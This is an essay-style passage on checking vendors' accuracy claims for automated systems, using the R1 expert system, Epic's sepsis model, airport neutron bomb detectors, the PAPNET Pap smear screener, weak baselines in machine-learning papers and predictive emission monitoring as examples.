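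The fullest account of those years is *R1 Revisited* by Judith Bachant of Digital and McDermott (*AI Magazine*, vol. 5, no. 3, 1984). According to a summary in KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned online history, R1 had about 3,300 rules and 5,500 component descriptions by November 1983. The same summary describes how wrong and missing rules could become rare while missing component descriptions remained a real problem because Digital kept releasing new products. A measured success rate would therefore go out of date even if nobody changed the rules.

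An accuracy of 95% or more by the mid-1980s is plausible, given several years of daily corrections and the company's growing reliance on the program. But no one can check that figure without a definition of an error or a known sample of orders. The two well-documented results, from the test in 1979 and the factories in 1980, both support an accuracy of about three orders in four on the strict count.

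McDermott worried that Digital's expectations for R1 would remain too high. He thought many of R1's supporters saw it as an ordinary program, which programmers can in principle finish and rid of bugs. He considered it more like a human expert, who still makes occasional mistakes after a long apprenticeship. He was unsure whether a large company would be willing to give much responsibility to a program it knew to be fallible.

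### The Epic sepsis model at a new hospital

Digital planned to use R1 itself and tested it on its own orders. Hospitals that buy prediction software, by contrast, often start with results from elsewhere. External validation tests a system on data from a site or group not involved in building it, to show whether those results carry over.

Epic Systems, a US company whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, sold a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model repeatedly calculates a risk score from a patient's record, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic built the model with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without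 it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from late 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The AUC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64). With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including only 843 of those with sepsis (33%). About one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already noticed, since it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

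The sample was large enough to make chance a minor issue. The 95% interval for the detection rate is only about 31% to 35%, compared with a range of 23 percentage points for R1's success rate. However, the interval reflects only chance in which patients came to Michigan in that period. A second hospital could get a result well outside it because of differences such as how sick its patients are or how promptly its doctors order tests. The study was external validation but not a third-party check, because Michigan Medicine was an Epic customer.

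As with R1, the two sides disagreed about what to count. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and had tied its onset to treatment, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. Epic replied that the study was hypothetical and left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. Tuning the alert threshold would not have changed the published AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds, but refitting the model to a hospital's own patients might have helped. In 2022, STAT News reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changing its definition of sepsis onset, and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Epic thereby partly conceded the critics' point. The Michigan result therefore applies to the original version, and each hospital's retrained version needs its own test.

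A later study from the University of Michigan suggested why a developer's figures could greatly overstate the benefit to patients. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *NEJM AI*, scored the model on about 77,000 hospital stays and varied the point at which they stopped counting its predictions. With predictions from the whole stay, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test for suspected serious infection. Much of the model's apparent skill probably came from signs in the record that doctors already suspected an infection. Scores that rise after a doctor has ordered the test can still raise the AUC, but they come too late to warn the doctor.

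## False alarms, rare events and blind tests

Bombs in airline luggage are far rarer than sepsis in hospitals, so almost every alarm from a bomb detector is false, even if the machine works as its maker says. A buyer therefore needs to know the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate. In 1989 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had impressive figures for the first two and issued a rule meant to put hundreds of detectors into airports.

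### How the detector reached a decision

The detector used thermal neutron analysis (TNA), which finds explosives by detecting their nitrogen. A conveyor belt carries each suitcase past a radioactive source that exposes it to slow neutrons. A nitrogen nucleus that absorbs a neutron can give off a gamma ray with an energy of 10.8 million electronvolts. Detectors around the bag count these rays, and a computer uses the counts to make a rough three-dimensional map of the nitrogen. Explosives are typically 9 to 35% nitrogen by weight, but wool, leather and nylon contain it too. A block of explosive shows up as a dense lump and a wool coat as a diffuse cloud, so the computer has to analyze the pattern of nitrogen as well as the total.

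Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) developed the machine under an FAA contract. Its patent, *Multi-sensor explosive detection system using an artificial neural system* (1992), describes two ways to make the final decision: linear discriminant analysis and a three-layer neural network. The first, a conventional statistical rule, multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds the results and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. This method required engineers to sort the bags into groups, such as large heavy suitcases, and choose suitable measurements for each group.

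SAIC compared the two on bags it had kept out of the fitting. At false alarm rates above 1.75%, the network cut false alarms by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points, which would save an airport 9 to 12 searches for every 600 bags. Below 1.75%, the network did substantially worse. Its scores bunched at the two ends of the scale, and a few harmless bags scored almost as high as bags with explosives, so a threshold high enough to clear those bags also missed many bombs.

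The machines installed at airports probably used a neural network, but the tests that had persuaded the FAA, which produced the best-known results, probably used the statistical rule, discriminant analysis. In *Detection of explosives in checked airline baggage using an artificial neural system*, Shea and Lin (1989), who both worked for SAIC, applied a network to data from the prototype's field tests and called discriminant analysis the standard technique. According to COMAP's *Neural Networks*, a teaching module, the company then switched to a network to meet its FAA deadline. *Programming Paradigms*, a magazine column from August 1989, repeated a caller's remark that the new detector at New York's Kennedy Airport was a neural net. *Technology Against Terrorism* (1991), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, also described the system as using neural networks, but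 the office's staff had not examined the algorithms.

### The figures SAIC gave Congress

SAIC's statement to a congressional subcommittee, *Thermal Neutron Activation (TNA) Explosive Detection System (EDS)* (Bozorgmanesh, 1990), reported 95% accuracy and 5% false positives from tests at California airports. The machine handled ten bags a minute and, according to the statement, could detect small quantities of explosives. "Accuracy" here meant the detection rate, since the Office of Technology Assessment gave the same 95% as the probability of detection. A year earlier, in the Los Angeles Times' *Detectors Designed to Sniff Out Plastic Explosives*, Bozorgmanesh had called 95% "a compromise", because reaching 100% would mean more false alarms.

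The figures came from tests that the FAA and SAIC designed and ran together at Los Angeles and San Francisco airports in 1987 and 1988. The testers attached simulated explosives to the outside of the luggage, where a terrorist would be unlikely to put them. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this a serious defect in tests of a machine that learns from examples, because the machine's error rates on realistically packed bags could be quite different.

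Results were much worse at Kennedy Airport, where testing began in September 1989. The false alarm rate was well above 5%. An added X-ray unit reduced it, but the remaining false alarms would still have clogged the airport if the machine had screened every bag. The machines were also slower than SAIC had told Congress. *Explosives Detection Keeps Pace With Modern Technology* (McGuire, 1992) explains that doors had to close around each bag to contain the radiation, so staff had to space the bags 52 to 60 inches apart instead of 36. The belt moved 30 feet a minute, so it carried six or seven bags a minute at that spacing.

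### What a single alarm means

Suppose that a machine does achieve SAIC's figures. It screens 600 bags an hour, so a false alarm rate of 5% gives 30 false alarms an hour. Suppose also that one bag in ten million contains a bomb. With d, f and b again standing for the detection rate, false alarm rate and base rate, the share of alarms that are real is

b × d ÷ [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

On average, ten million bags produce 0.95 real alarms and about 500,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 526,000 is real. A machine running day and night would take two years to sound that many alarms.

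The base rate in this example is assumed, but a higher one leads to much the same conclusion. McGuire repeats an illustration from the Office of Technology Assessment with ten attempted bombings among 40 million international boardings in a year. If each passenger checks one bag, about one alarm in 210,000 is real. The detection rate also matters because, at 90%, one of the ten bombs would get through.

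Such alarms can still be useful. Staff who search 30 bags an hour instead of all 600 would find 95% of the bombs, if they still search carefully after years of finding nothing. But an airport may not be able to search 30 bags an hour. The Office of Technology Assessment knew of one country that could closely inspect about 3% of checked bags, or 18 an hour in this example, without making passengers check in more than two hours early.

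An airport can reduce searches by adding a second detector and searching only the bags that set off both. Two machines with false alarm rates of 20% each would together have a rate of 4%, if their errors are independent. But the detection rates multiply too, so two machines that each catch 95% of bombs would together catch only about 90%. Errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, since the same dense bag may cause errors in both machines. The airport can also raise the base rate of bombs among the bags it scans. If interviews and background checks could safely rule out 90% of passengers, there would be a tenth as many false alarms and each alarm would be ten times as likely to be real. In 1993 a committee of the National Academies concluded that no single technology could combine high detection with few false alarms at an acceptable cost to airports, and it discussed combining several.

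### Smaller bombs and lower thresholds

The strongest objection in 1989 was that the FAA had set the detection threshold too high. It had asked for a machine that could detect about 2.5 pounds of explosive, the amount experts then thought necessary to bring down an airliner. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. By the following September, experts believed it had weighed less than a pound, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA's New Bomb Detector Flawed, Researchers Say*. Other estimates put it at one to two pounds. There had been earlier warnings that the specification was too lax, since similarly small bombs had killed one passenger in 1982 and four in 1986.

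Lee Grodzins, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who advised the FAA, told the newspaper that SAIC's machine had met its design criteria. Nobody knew whether SAIC could improve it enough to find smaller bombs. Tsahi Gozani, who had developed it at SAIC, conceded that the false positive rate would rise "dramatically" if the machine had to detect them.

This happens because a smaller charge contains less nitrogen, so its score is closer to that of an ordinary suitcase. A threshold low enough to catch it also flags more ordinary suitcases. The table shows the effect with invented figures. It assumes that scores for each kind of bag follow bell curves of equal width and that explosives raise the average score in proportion to their weight. The second row matches SAIC's claim for a 2.5-pound bomb.

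| Threshold | False alarm rate | False alarms per 600 bags | Detection rate, 2.5 pounds | Detection rate, 1 pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 2% | 12 | 89% | 23% |
| SAIC's claim | 5% | 30 | 95% | 37% |
| Lower | 20% | 120 | 99% | 68% |
| Much lower | 63% | about 380 | over 99% | 95% |

In this example, catching 95% of one-pound bombs means searching well over half of all luggage. The real figures may be better or worse. The Office of Technology Assessment found little public data on the trade-off. It reported that in one test Gozani described, SAIC kept detection at 95% for a smaller amount of explosive, and the false alarm rate rose to a high level.

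Gozani argued that an imperfect system was far better than nothing and that TNA would improve. This is a reasonable argument for a trial, but a weak one for making airlines spend so much on a machine that might miss the kind of bomb that had prompted the purchase. A presidential commission on aviation security opposed deployment in May 1990. It objected that the equipment could not detect the amount of explosive widely believed to have destroyed Flight 103 without an unacceptably high rate of false alarms (quoted in Flight Safety Foundation, 1994).

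At the time, the FAA planned to make US airlines buy 150 machines for $175 million, according to TIME's *False Alarms or No Alarms?*. The purchase did not go ahead. By 1991 the FAA had bought six machines for about $15 million, and SAIC had no committed orders for more. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) said the programme had slowed. Smith (1994), in *Thermal neutron analysis (TNA) airport deployment*, still counted six airport systems.

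SAIC's figures of 95% and 5% were therefore correct for large simulated bombs on the outside of suitcases, and the Kennedy tests provided corrected figures for airport use. The claim about small quantities was not true at a workable false alarm rate. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1991 that TNA alone did not appear adequate for finding "small but deadly quantities" of explosive.

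### Blind tests by the buyer

An airport can easily measure a detector's false alarm rate, because almost every alarm on a passenger's bag is false. But ordinary use gives almost no information about the detection rate. SAIC's *Technical updates from the TNA operations program*, a 1994 conference paper, reported data from more than a million bags, along with one arrest and the discovery of illicit materials. If one bag in ten million contains a bomb, there is a 90% chance that a million bags contain none. Someone has to plant explosives to measure the detection rate, and the result depends heavily on who plants them.

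The FAA's own staff planted the explosives when the agency tested a later method, pulsed fast neutron transmission spectroscopy. This method sends fast neutrons through a suitcase and uses the ones that come out the other side to calculate how much hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen lies behind each small square of the image. The University of Oregon had built one such system. The university team's paper, *Results of Blind Tests for Explosives in Luggage Using Fast-Neutron Transmission Spectroscopy*, describes two weeks of single-blind tests in September 1996, in which the testers knew which bags contained explosives but the machine's operators did not.

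The National Academies' *Laboratory Tests of Pulsed Fast Neutron Transmission Spectroscopy*, part of a review by a National Research Council panel, gives the results of a test in which the FAA's tester put explosives in 75 of 134 suitcases, hiding some in metal pipes, in radios or behind books. The Oregon team analysed the scans in several ways.

| Method | Bags with explosives detected (of 75) | False alarms (of 59 harmless bags) |
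|---|---|---|
| Software looking for suspicious squares next to each other | 67 (89%) | 8 (14%) |
| Software looking for suspicious shapes | 70 (93%) | 7 (12%) |
| Shape software with a human operator | 71 (95%) | 13 (22%) |
| Software adjusted after the test | 70 (93%) | 0 |

The human operator's judgment led to one more bomb being found and six more false alarms, which is much the same effect as lowering the threshold. With the first method, 67 of 75 alarms were correct, but most of the bags contained explosives. In an airport with one bomb per ten million bags, the same error rates would mean that only about one alarm in 1.5 million was real.

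The team had used the test data to adjust the software, so the bottom row is not a blind result. The National Academies panel warned that such software may do worse on new bags. The panel put the adjusted false alarm rate at 4.5%, counting six alarms that pointed to the wrong part of a bag that did contain explosives. Even with no alarms on 59 harmless bags, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, the upper end of the 95% interval. At 600 bags an hour, a 6% rate would mean 36 false alarms an hour.

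Having the buyer run a blind test prevents several problems that can affect even an honest demonstration by the maker:

- The maker cannot choose the cases. The Oregon team expected the explosives to follow a written test plan, but the FAA arranged them differently. Seven of the eight that the first method missed were smaller than the team had expected to detect.
- Operators cannot let their knowledge of a bag's contents influence a doubtful decision. This matters most when a person makes the final judgment, as in the third row of the table.
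- The maker has to commit to its answers before learning the right ones, so nobody can mistake the bottom row for the machine's performance on unfamiliar bags.

The buyer can still set the wrong test. Blinding, for example, would not have corrected the FAA's 2.5-pound specification for TNA. The buyer may also want the product to succeed. The Office of Technology Assessment wanted an independent body to test detectors partly because the FAA had funded particular technologies for years. In a single-blind test, the tester knows the answers and could unintentionally give them away. A double-blind test avoids this by keeping the answers from everyone who deals with the operators.

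### A network trained on suitcases and tested on cargo

In September 1997 the FAA ran blind tests on a similar machine from Tensor Technology. With help from an operator, it detected 94% of one class of explosives but only 52% of another, Class A, which it had to detect to win FAA certification. The false alarm rate was 25%. A neural network working automatically detected 88% of explosives of all classes, with a false alarm rate of 24%. These figures leave out ten scans in which the explosive may have been outside the detector's view.

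The FAA also tested the network on loose cargo (boxes with varied contents), although Tensor had trained it only on luggage. Overall detection fell to 70%, and detection of Class A explosives was 40%.

Unfamiliar input is probably only part of the explanation. Six of the 17 missed explosives were in containers so dense that the neutrons coming through were indistinguishable from background noise, so training on cargo would not have helped the network find them. Even if it had found all six, its detection rate would have been only about 80%. The change from suitcases to boxes, or a different mix of explosives, may have caused the other 11 misses. Training a second network on cargo and running it on the same scans would have helped to separate these explanations.

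The network raised no false alarms on cargo, compared with a rate of 24%, but only four of the 60 scans were of cargo without explosives. The National Academies panel considered the false alarm result statistically meaningless. A machine with a false alarm rate of 24% would raise no alarms on four harmless scans about one time in three.

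## Better than what? The choice of comparator

Detection and false alarm rates describe a system by itself. A buyer also needs to know how the alternative would perform. In the 1990s, Neuromedical Systems sold a neural network called PAPNET for rechecking Pap smears, the standard screening test for cervical cancer. The company's best-known claim was that PAPNET found 7.1 times as many missed cases as people did when they rechecked smears. A large study supported the figure, but a laboratory could not work out from this ratio how many extra cases PAPNET would find.

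### How PAPNET worked

To take a Pap smear, a doctor or nurse scrapes cells from the cervix and spreads them on a glass slide. A cytologist, a specialist in examining cells, then searches the slide under a microscope for cells that are cancerous or might become so. PAPNET's co-inventor Mark Rutenberg said there might be ten such cells among 300,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* (1990). The system narrowed the search in four steps, which Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt (1996), in *Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service*, describe:

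1. A cytologist reads the slide in the usual way, and the laboratory sends it to a scanning centre.
2. An automated microscope with a video camera scans the slide, and a first program selects images of possible interest.
3. The neural network ranks these images and saves the top 128.
4. A cytologist looks through the 128 images on a screen. If any cell looks suspicious, the cytologist goes back to the slide itself and, if necessary, reads all of it again.

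PAPNET's network selected 128 images from each smear but did not give a diagnosis. A person had to recognise any abnormal cell in those images, so any detection rate for PAPNET measures the network and the person together. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the system in November 1995. According to *Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*, as of December 1997 laboratories could use it only on smears that a person had already read as negative.

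### The company's figures, 1990 to 1996

In 1990 the company said that PAPNET, which then displayed 64 cells, had never missed a cancerous smear in its in-house tests. The Los Angeles Times added that academic studies to confirm this were years away. The claim did not include the number of smears tested. If 100 of them were cancerous, the true miss rate could still have been nearly 4%, the upper end of the 95% interval. The claim also had no comparator, and if the cancers were obvious, a cytologist might have found them all too.

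Test results for PAPNET had been published by the time an FDA advisory panel considered it in August 1995. *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet*, in The Spokesman-Review, reported that PAPNET caught 517 of the 534 abnormal smears (97%) in a test of 1,247, and that laboratories missed abnormal cells about 30% of the time. Comparing PAPNET's 97% with the laboratories' implied 70% is unreliable because the figures come from different smears, and the choice of smears can decide the result. The human score can range from zero, if the test uses only abnormal smears that people have already passed as normal, to 100%, if it uses only those they have already flagged.

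The company's other test for the panel used old negative smears from 228 women who had since developed cervical cancer or an advanced precancerous lesion. Using PAPNET, reviewers found missed abnormalities in smears from 72 of the women. A company scientist said that 92% of "those women" could have been diagnosed at least a year earlier. If she meant the 72, that is about 66 women, or 29% of the 228. The laboratories scored zero by design, because the test included only smears they had read as negative. A second cytologist with just a microscope would presumably also have found some of the missed cells.

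Koss, Sherman and colleagues, in *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears* (1997), published the full study, which also covered 9,666 ordinary negative smears from the same ten laboratories. PAPNET found definite lesions in 127 of them. The paper describes this result in three ways:

- Lesions turned up in 1.3% of the negative smears.
- The laboratories' detection of lesions would rise by 25%.
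- PAPNET's yield was 5.1 times that of the laboratories' usual quality-control rescreening.

All three may be correct, but they leave very different impressions. The last two depend on past records from only some of the laboratories, because nobody rescreened the same slides by hand for comparison.

In October 1996 the FDA let the company advertise a still larger ratio. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*, a trade-press notice, reports the approved claim that PAPNET would find at least 7.1 false negatives (abnormal smears that the laboratory had passed as normal) for every one that people found by rechecking the same number of negative smears. The supporting study covered more than 16,000 patients. The claim names its comparator, and the comparison is fair because both methods check equal numbers of smears, but the claim omits how many false negatives either method finds.

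### A third look at 5,478 smears

*PAPNET-Assisted Rescreening of Cervical Smears* (O'Leary, Tellado and colleagues, 1998), a study from the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology in Washington, examined 5,478 smears from women and girls aged 12 to 88 at Air Force clinics in the United States and Japan. Each smear had already been judged normal or benign twice, at the first reading and in a second check by hand. Reviewers of the PAPNET images then sent 1,614 of them (29%) back to the microscope. Chang and Blank, in *PAPNET-Assisted Re-screening of Cervical Smears*, explain that most of these, 1,166, went back because the images showed no cells from the inner part of the cervix. Cancers usually start where the inner and outer parts meet, so a smear without inner cells may be inadequate. In 22% of these cases, the cells were in fact on the slide.

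A panel of three cytotechnologists and three pathologists reviewed eleven smears and reclassified six as abnormal, or one in 913 of all the smears studied. With only six cases the true rate is uncertain, and the 95% interval runs from about one in 420 to one in 2,500. None of the six contained a definite lesion. Five had atypical squamous cells, which may or may not matter. The sixth had atypical glandular cells, and follow-up found a low-grade lesion in that patient.

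O'Leary and colleagues put the cost of PAPNET at between $5,825 and $33,781 for each reclassified smear. *Automated Pap Smear Screening May Be Cost-Prohibitive* (1998), a news summary in JAMA, which had also published the study, quoted only the upper figure. It compared this with $1,065 for each abnormal smear found by manual rescreening and said PAPNET cost 20 to 30 times as much. The lower figure is only about five and a half times the cost of manual rescreening. *Screening with PapNet is better, but cost/benefit ratio questioned* (1998), an article for managers of women's health centres, gives prices of about $50 a slide for PAPNET and $3 for manual rescreening.

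The comparison in cost per case is also unfair to PAPNET in one respect, because manual rescreening came first and removed the abnormal smears that people could find. PAPNET had to look for those that remained. A third manual reading of the same 5,478 slides would probably have cost far more than $1,065 per case.

### A large ratio and a small gain

A ratio of 7.1 is compatible with almost any number of extra cases. The table below keeps the ratio at 7.1 and PAPNET's extra cost at $47 a slide over a manual check. The table's first column is invented.

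| Missed cases found by hand, per 10,000 smears | Found with PAPNET | Extra cases | Smears checked per extra case | Extra cost per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 142 | 122 | 82 | $3,900 |
| 2 | 14.2 | 12.2 | 820 | $38,500 |
| 0.2 | 1.42 | 1.22 | 8,200 | $385,000 |

The middle row is close to the Armed Forces result, so one case in 913 does not by itself contradict the company's claim. But the study's cost figures make the ratio doubtful for that laboratory. At $3 a slide, a cost of $1,065 per case implies that manual rescreening found about one abnormal smear in 355. If PAPNET could find 7.1 times as many, it should have found more than 90 further cases among smears that had passed the manual check, but it found six. This estimate is rough, because it combines figures from two articles and the panel may have set a stricter standard than the company's study. Still, such a large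 shortfall suggests that the ratio of 7.1 did not hold in a laboratory whose manual checks worked well.

Even if the ratio of 7.1 is correct, it compares missed cases found per slide, and the result changes if the comparison is by money or by cytologists' time. For the price of one PAPNET check, a laboratory could re-examine 16 or 17 slides by hand and find more than twice as many missed cases. Most laboratories had plenty of slides left to re-examine, since the usual standard in the United States was to recheck a random 10% of negative smears. If cytologists' time is scarce, though, PAPNET looks better than the company claimed. At the Sydney laboratory where Farnsworth and colleagues worked, cytologists got through an average of 126 slides a day with PAPNET and 42 by hand. At 7.1 times the yield per slide, a day's work with PAPNET would find about 21 times as many missed cases as a day's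 work by hand.

The company objected that O'Leary had studied a "skewed" population of military women who were younger and healthier than average. O'Leary answered that his sample also included dependants and retirees. He conceded that these women had good access to care, but said that patients in managed-care plans had similar access and that he did not know whether this mattered. A healthier population could partly explain the figure of one in 913, because any method finds fewer missed cases when fewer smears are abnormal. It does not explain the gap between PAPNET and manual rescreening, because a low base rate reduces the yield of both.

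A gynaecologist who offered PAPNET to his patients raised a more serious difficulty in the same article. He said the Armed Forces had some of the best readers in the world, while ordinary laboratories had tired staff on Friday afternoons. The better the first readers are, the less there is for anyone to find afterwards. Results from other laboratories fit this explanation:

| Where the smears came from | Negative smears rechecked with PAPNET | Reclassified as abnormal | Rate |
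|---|---|---|---|
| Ten laboratories (definite lesions only) | 9,666 | 127 | 1 in 76 |
| One Sydney laboratory | 54,658 | 266 | 1 in 205 |
| Armed Forces, after two readings by hand | 5,478 | 6 | 1 in 913 |

Different patients and definitions of "abnormal" probably explain part of the spread. A laboratory would have had to test PAPNET on its own slides to learn its own figure.

The Sydney study is the most useful of the three for judging the benefit to patients, because it was large, used every negative smear from routine work, and had no financial tie to the company. PAPNET increased the detection of abnormal smears by 7%, whereas the company claimed up to 30%. Biopsies confirmed 22 advanced precancerous lesions that the first reading had missed, or about one for every 2,500 smears. Farnsworth and colleagues considered the gain worthwhile but did not study the cost. At the US price of $50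 a slide, each lesion would have cost about $124,000 to find. The study compared PAPNET with no second reading, so a cheaper manual check might also have found some of the 22.

### The bankruptcy and the accuracy of PAPNET

Neuromedical Systems filed for bankruptcy in March 1999. Investors had once valued it at $400 million, but a rival, AutoCyte, bid about $12 million for its intellectual property, according to In Vivo's *Demise of a Wall Street Star*.

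Laboratories had several commercial reasons not to buy PAPNET. In 1990 the company had expected to charge $5 a smear, but by the late 1990s rescreening cost $30 to $40, compared with $8 to $12 for the competing AutoPap system. CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* explains that AutoPap could also run in the laboratory, while PAPNET slides had to go to the manufacturer. Most insurers did not pay for PAPNET. The FDA had approved it only as an additional check, so it added to a laboratory's costs without replacing the first reading.

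The bankruptcy is therefore good evidence that too few customers thought the extra cases were worth the price, but we can infer little from it about PAPNET's accuracy. O'Leary himself called PAPNET "safe and effective" and said it would make a lot of sense to use if it became cheaper.

Better evidence comes from a trial published five years after the bankruptcy, which French (2004) summarises in *PAPNET vs. Manual Reading of Pap Smears*. Irwig and colleagues had 21,747 smears read both with PAPNET and by hand, in random order. Two experts and biopsy results settled the 372 disagreements. PAPNET made four more correct detections and two more false alarms, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers assumed that both readings were right whenever they agreed, so the trial could not reveal abnormalities that both missed. It does show that PAPNET was about as accurate as a cytologist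 when it replaced the first reading, a use the FDA had not approved by the end of 1997.

A system no better than a person can still find much that people have missed if the two make different mistakes, and the Sydney results suggest that PAPNET and the human readers did. Besides the 54,658 negative smears, the laboratory ran PAPNET on a random 1,022 of the 3,840 smears that people had called abnormal. Reviewers using PAPNET passed 112 of these as negative, which would be about 420 if the same share held for all 3,840. None of the 112 was in the most serious categories, and some may have been false alarms by the first readers. So PAPNET used alone might have missed more borderline smears than the 266 it added. It was valuable as a second check that missed different smears, and the company's ratio for rescreening would have misled anyone who took it as a measure of how PAPNET compared with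 a cytologist.

### Baselines in machine-learning research

In research papers the comparator is usually called a baseline, and the people proposing the new method choose and run it themselves. In *A Quantitative Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms*, Prechelt (1996) examined 190 articles on learning algorithms for practical problems, published in four leading journals in 1993 and 1994. A third did not compare the algorithm with any existing one, and 29% used neither real data nor realistic simulated data. Prechelt also set what he called a very modest standard of at least two real or realistic problems and at least one alternative algorithm, and 78% of the articles failed it. He did the counting alone and without a second check, but he left doubtful papers out of the sample, and moderate errors would not change the conclusion.

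Two other surveys from the 1990s examined how well neural networks had been tested. Flexer (1996), in *Statistical Evaluation of Neural Network Experiments*, found that only three of 43 papers used a separate set of data for adjusting the network's settings. Researchers who adjust settings on the test data have the same problem as the Oregon team that tuned its bomb-detection software after the blind test. Adya and Collopy (1998), in *How Effective Are Neural Networks at Forecasting and Prediction?*, accepted 22 of 48 business forecasting studies as sound enough to count, and 18 of those favoured neural networks. A claim may therefore still be true even if the comparison behind it is too poor to support it.

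Later papers usually do include a baseline, so the main question is now whether it is a strong one. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, studied research on solving the equations of fluid flow and related physics. Engineers solve these equations with standard numerical methods, which are slow, and many researchers have trained neural networks to produce approximate solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim found 76 articles reporting that a network had outperformed a standard method, and applied two rules to each:

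- The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard method also runs much faster if the user accepts a rougher answer, so a quick, rough network should not race against a slow, precise calculation.
- The standard method must be an efficient one for that equation.

Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule. The two researchers then repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the standard method beat the network in seven. One network with a claimed 1,000-fold speed-up was ten times slower than the stronger baseline, while another with the same claim was only seven times faster. The researchers mostly chose highly cited papers on simpler problems, so the seven-in-ten result may not apply to the other articles.

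The rate of weak baselines varies between fields. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) applied similar rules to software that calculates the best shape for a structure. Eight of 28 speed claims (29%) failed, all because the two methods' results differed in quality. None failed because the standard method was inefficient, but the articles often gave too little information to judge its efficiency, so the true failure rate may be higher.

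A baseline can also be weak because researchers ran a good method badly. For *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used a language model to collect results from 885 papers on learning from networks of linked items, such as molecules. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly worse than it already had in another publication. The share of individual results with this problem was lower, at most 29.6% on any dataset, because a paper with ten baselines has ten chances to include a poor one. Some of the mismatches may also come from differences in test procedures.

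*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how published deep-learning methods, which use neural networks with many layers, compare with stronger baselines. It took 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a deep-learning method. The AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote a baseline program for each task, with no pretrained networks and a 30-minute limit on running time. The programs were only loosely "simple", since about 30% of those that produced a score used a neural-network library. In 12 of the 36 tasks, the typical baseline matched or beat the published method. In the other 24, the published method stayed ahead, though often by a small margin. Across all 36, the median baseline achieved 95.5% of the published method's improvement over a trivial rule, such as always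 predicting the average.

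## Repeated checks against a physical measurement

Most of the tests described so far took place once, before a purchase or for a publication. In the United States, some industrial neural networks have to pass a test every year for as long as a plant relies on them. These networks are used for predictive emission monitoring, which estimates a chimney's pollution from the plant's other instruments instead of measuring it with a gas analyser. Vendors claim the estimates are about as accurate as an analyser's readings. Testers can check this by measuring the gas, so they do not need a panel of experts to supply the right answers.

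### The boiler at Batesville

The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required many plants to monitor their emissions continuously. As Havener and Terhune (1993), in *Implementation of a Software CEM for NOx Emissions Monitoring*, explained, a set of gas analysers typically cost $150,000 to $300,000 to install and needed frequent recalibration. Engineers had already tried to estimate emissions from process data, but the results were too inaccurate and regulators resisted them. Havener worked for the software company Pavilion Technologies and Terhune for Eastman Chemical. Their companies built a new model for a gas-fired boiler at Eastman's plant in Batesville, Arkansas, in four steps:

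1. For five days, engineers measured the nitrogen oxides in the chimney with portable analysers while the boiler ran at a wide range of rates. The plant's control system recorded temperatures, flows and other process data at the same time.
2. Pavilion's software matched the two sets of records and fitted a neural network to them. The engineers started with all the available process data and dropped whatever had little effect on the estimate, which left 21 sensors.
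3. They fitted further models that estimated each sensor's reading from the other sensors, so that the system could notice a faulty one.
4. They installed everything on a control-room computer, and an outside firm compared the model's output with new measurements of the gas.

The third step, sensor validation, matters because a network will calculate an estimate even from a broken thermometer's readings. The US Environmental Protection Agency published an example plan for a Pavilion model on a chemical furnace. The plan, *Alternative Monitoring Protocol*, illustrates sensor validation with thermometers along a pipe. If two of them read 134 and 135.2 degrees and one between them reads 57, the middle one is probably wrong. The software raises an alarm and substitutes an estimate of about 134.6 until someone repairs the sensor.

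The outside firm tested the Batesville model in June 1993 while state officials watched, and Arkansas granted a permit in July. According to Havener and Terhune, developing the model and getting the permit took 60 days.

The sales claims soon went further than this one result. In September 1993, Callidus Technologies, which installed the software at refineries, advertised it in a sales sheet, *PEMS*, as "Guaranteed to pass RATA tests", the accuracy tests that regulators require. The company also told buyers that up to five sensors could fail before the model became invalid. Five was the limit for the Batesville boiler, which had 21 sensors. The furnace in the EPA's example had only eight inputs, so losing five would leave the model with only three. Callidus was more careful about accuracy, which it promised only for operating conditions that the training data covered.

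### The relative accuracy test

Regulators first adapted the test they already used for gas analysers. Reinermann and Keeler (1995), in *Predictive Emission Monitoring Systems*, described how Arkansas did this for Eastman. Texas started from the stricter federal acid rain rules but shortened their 30-day trial to two or three days. The EPA issued its own standard test in 2009. The procedure below follows the current version, *Performance Specification 16* (2023).

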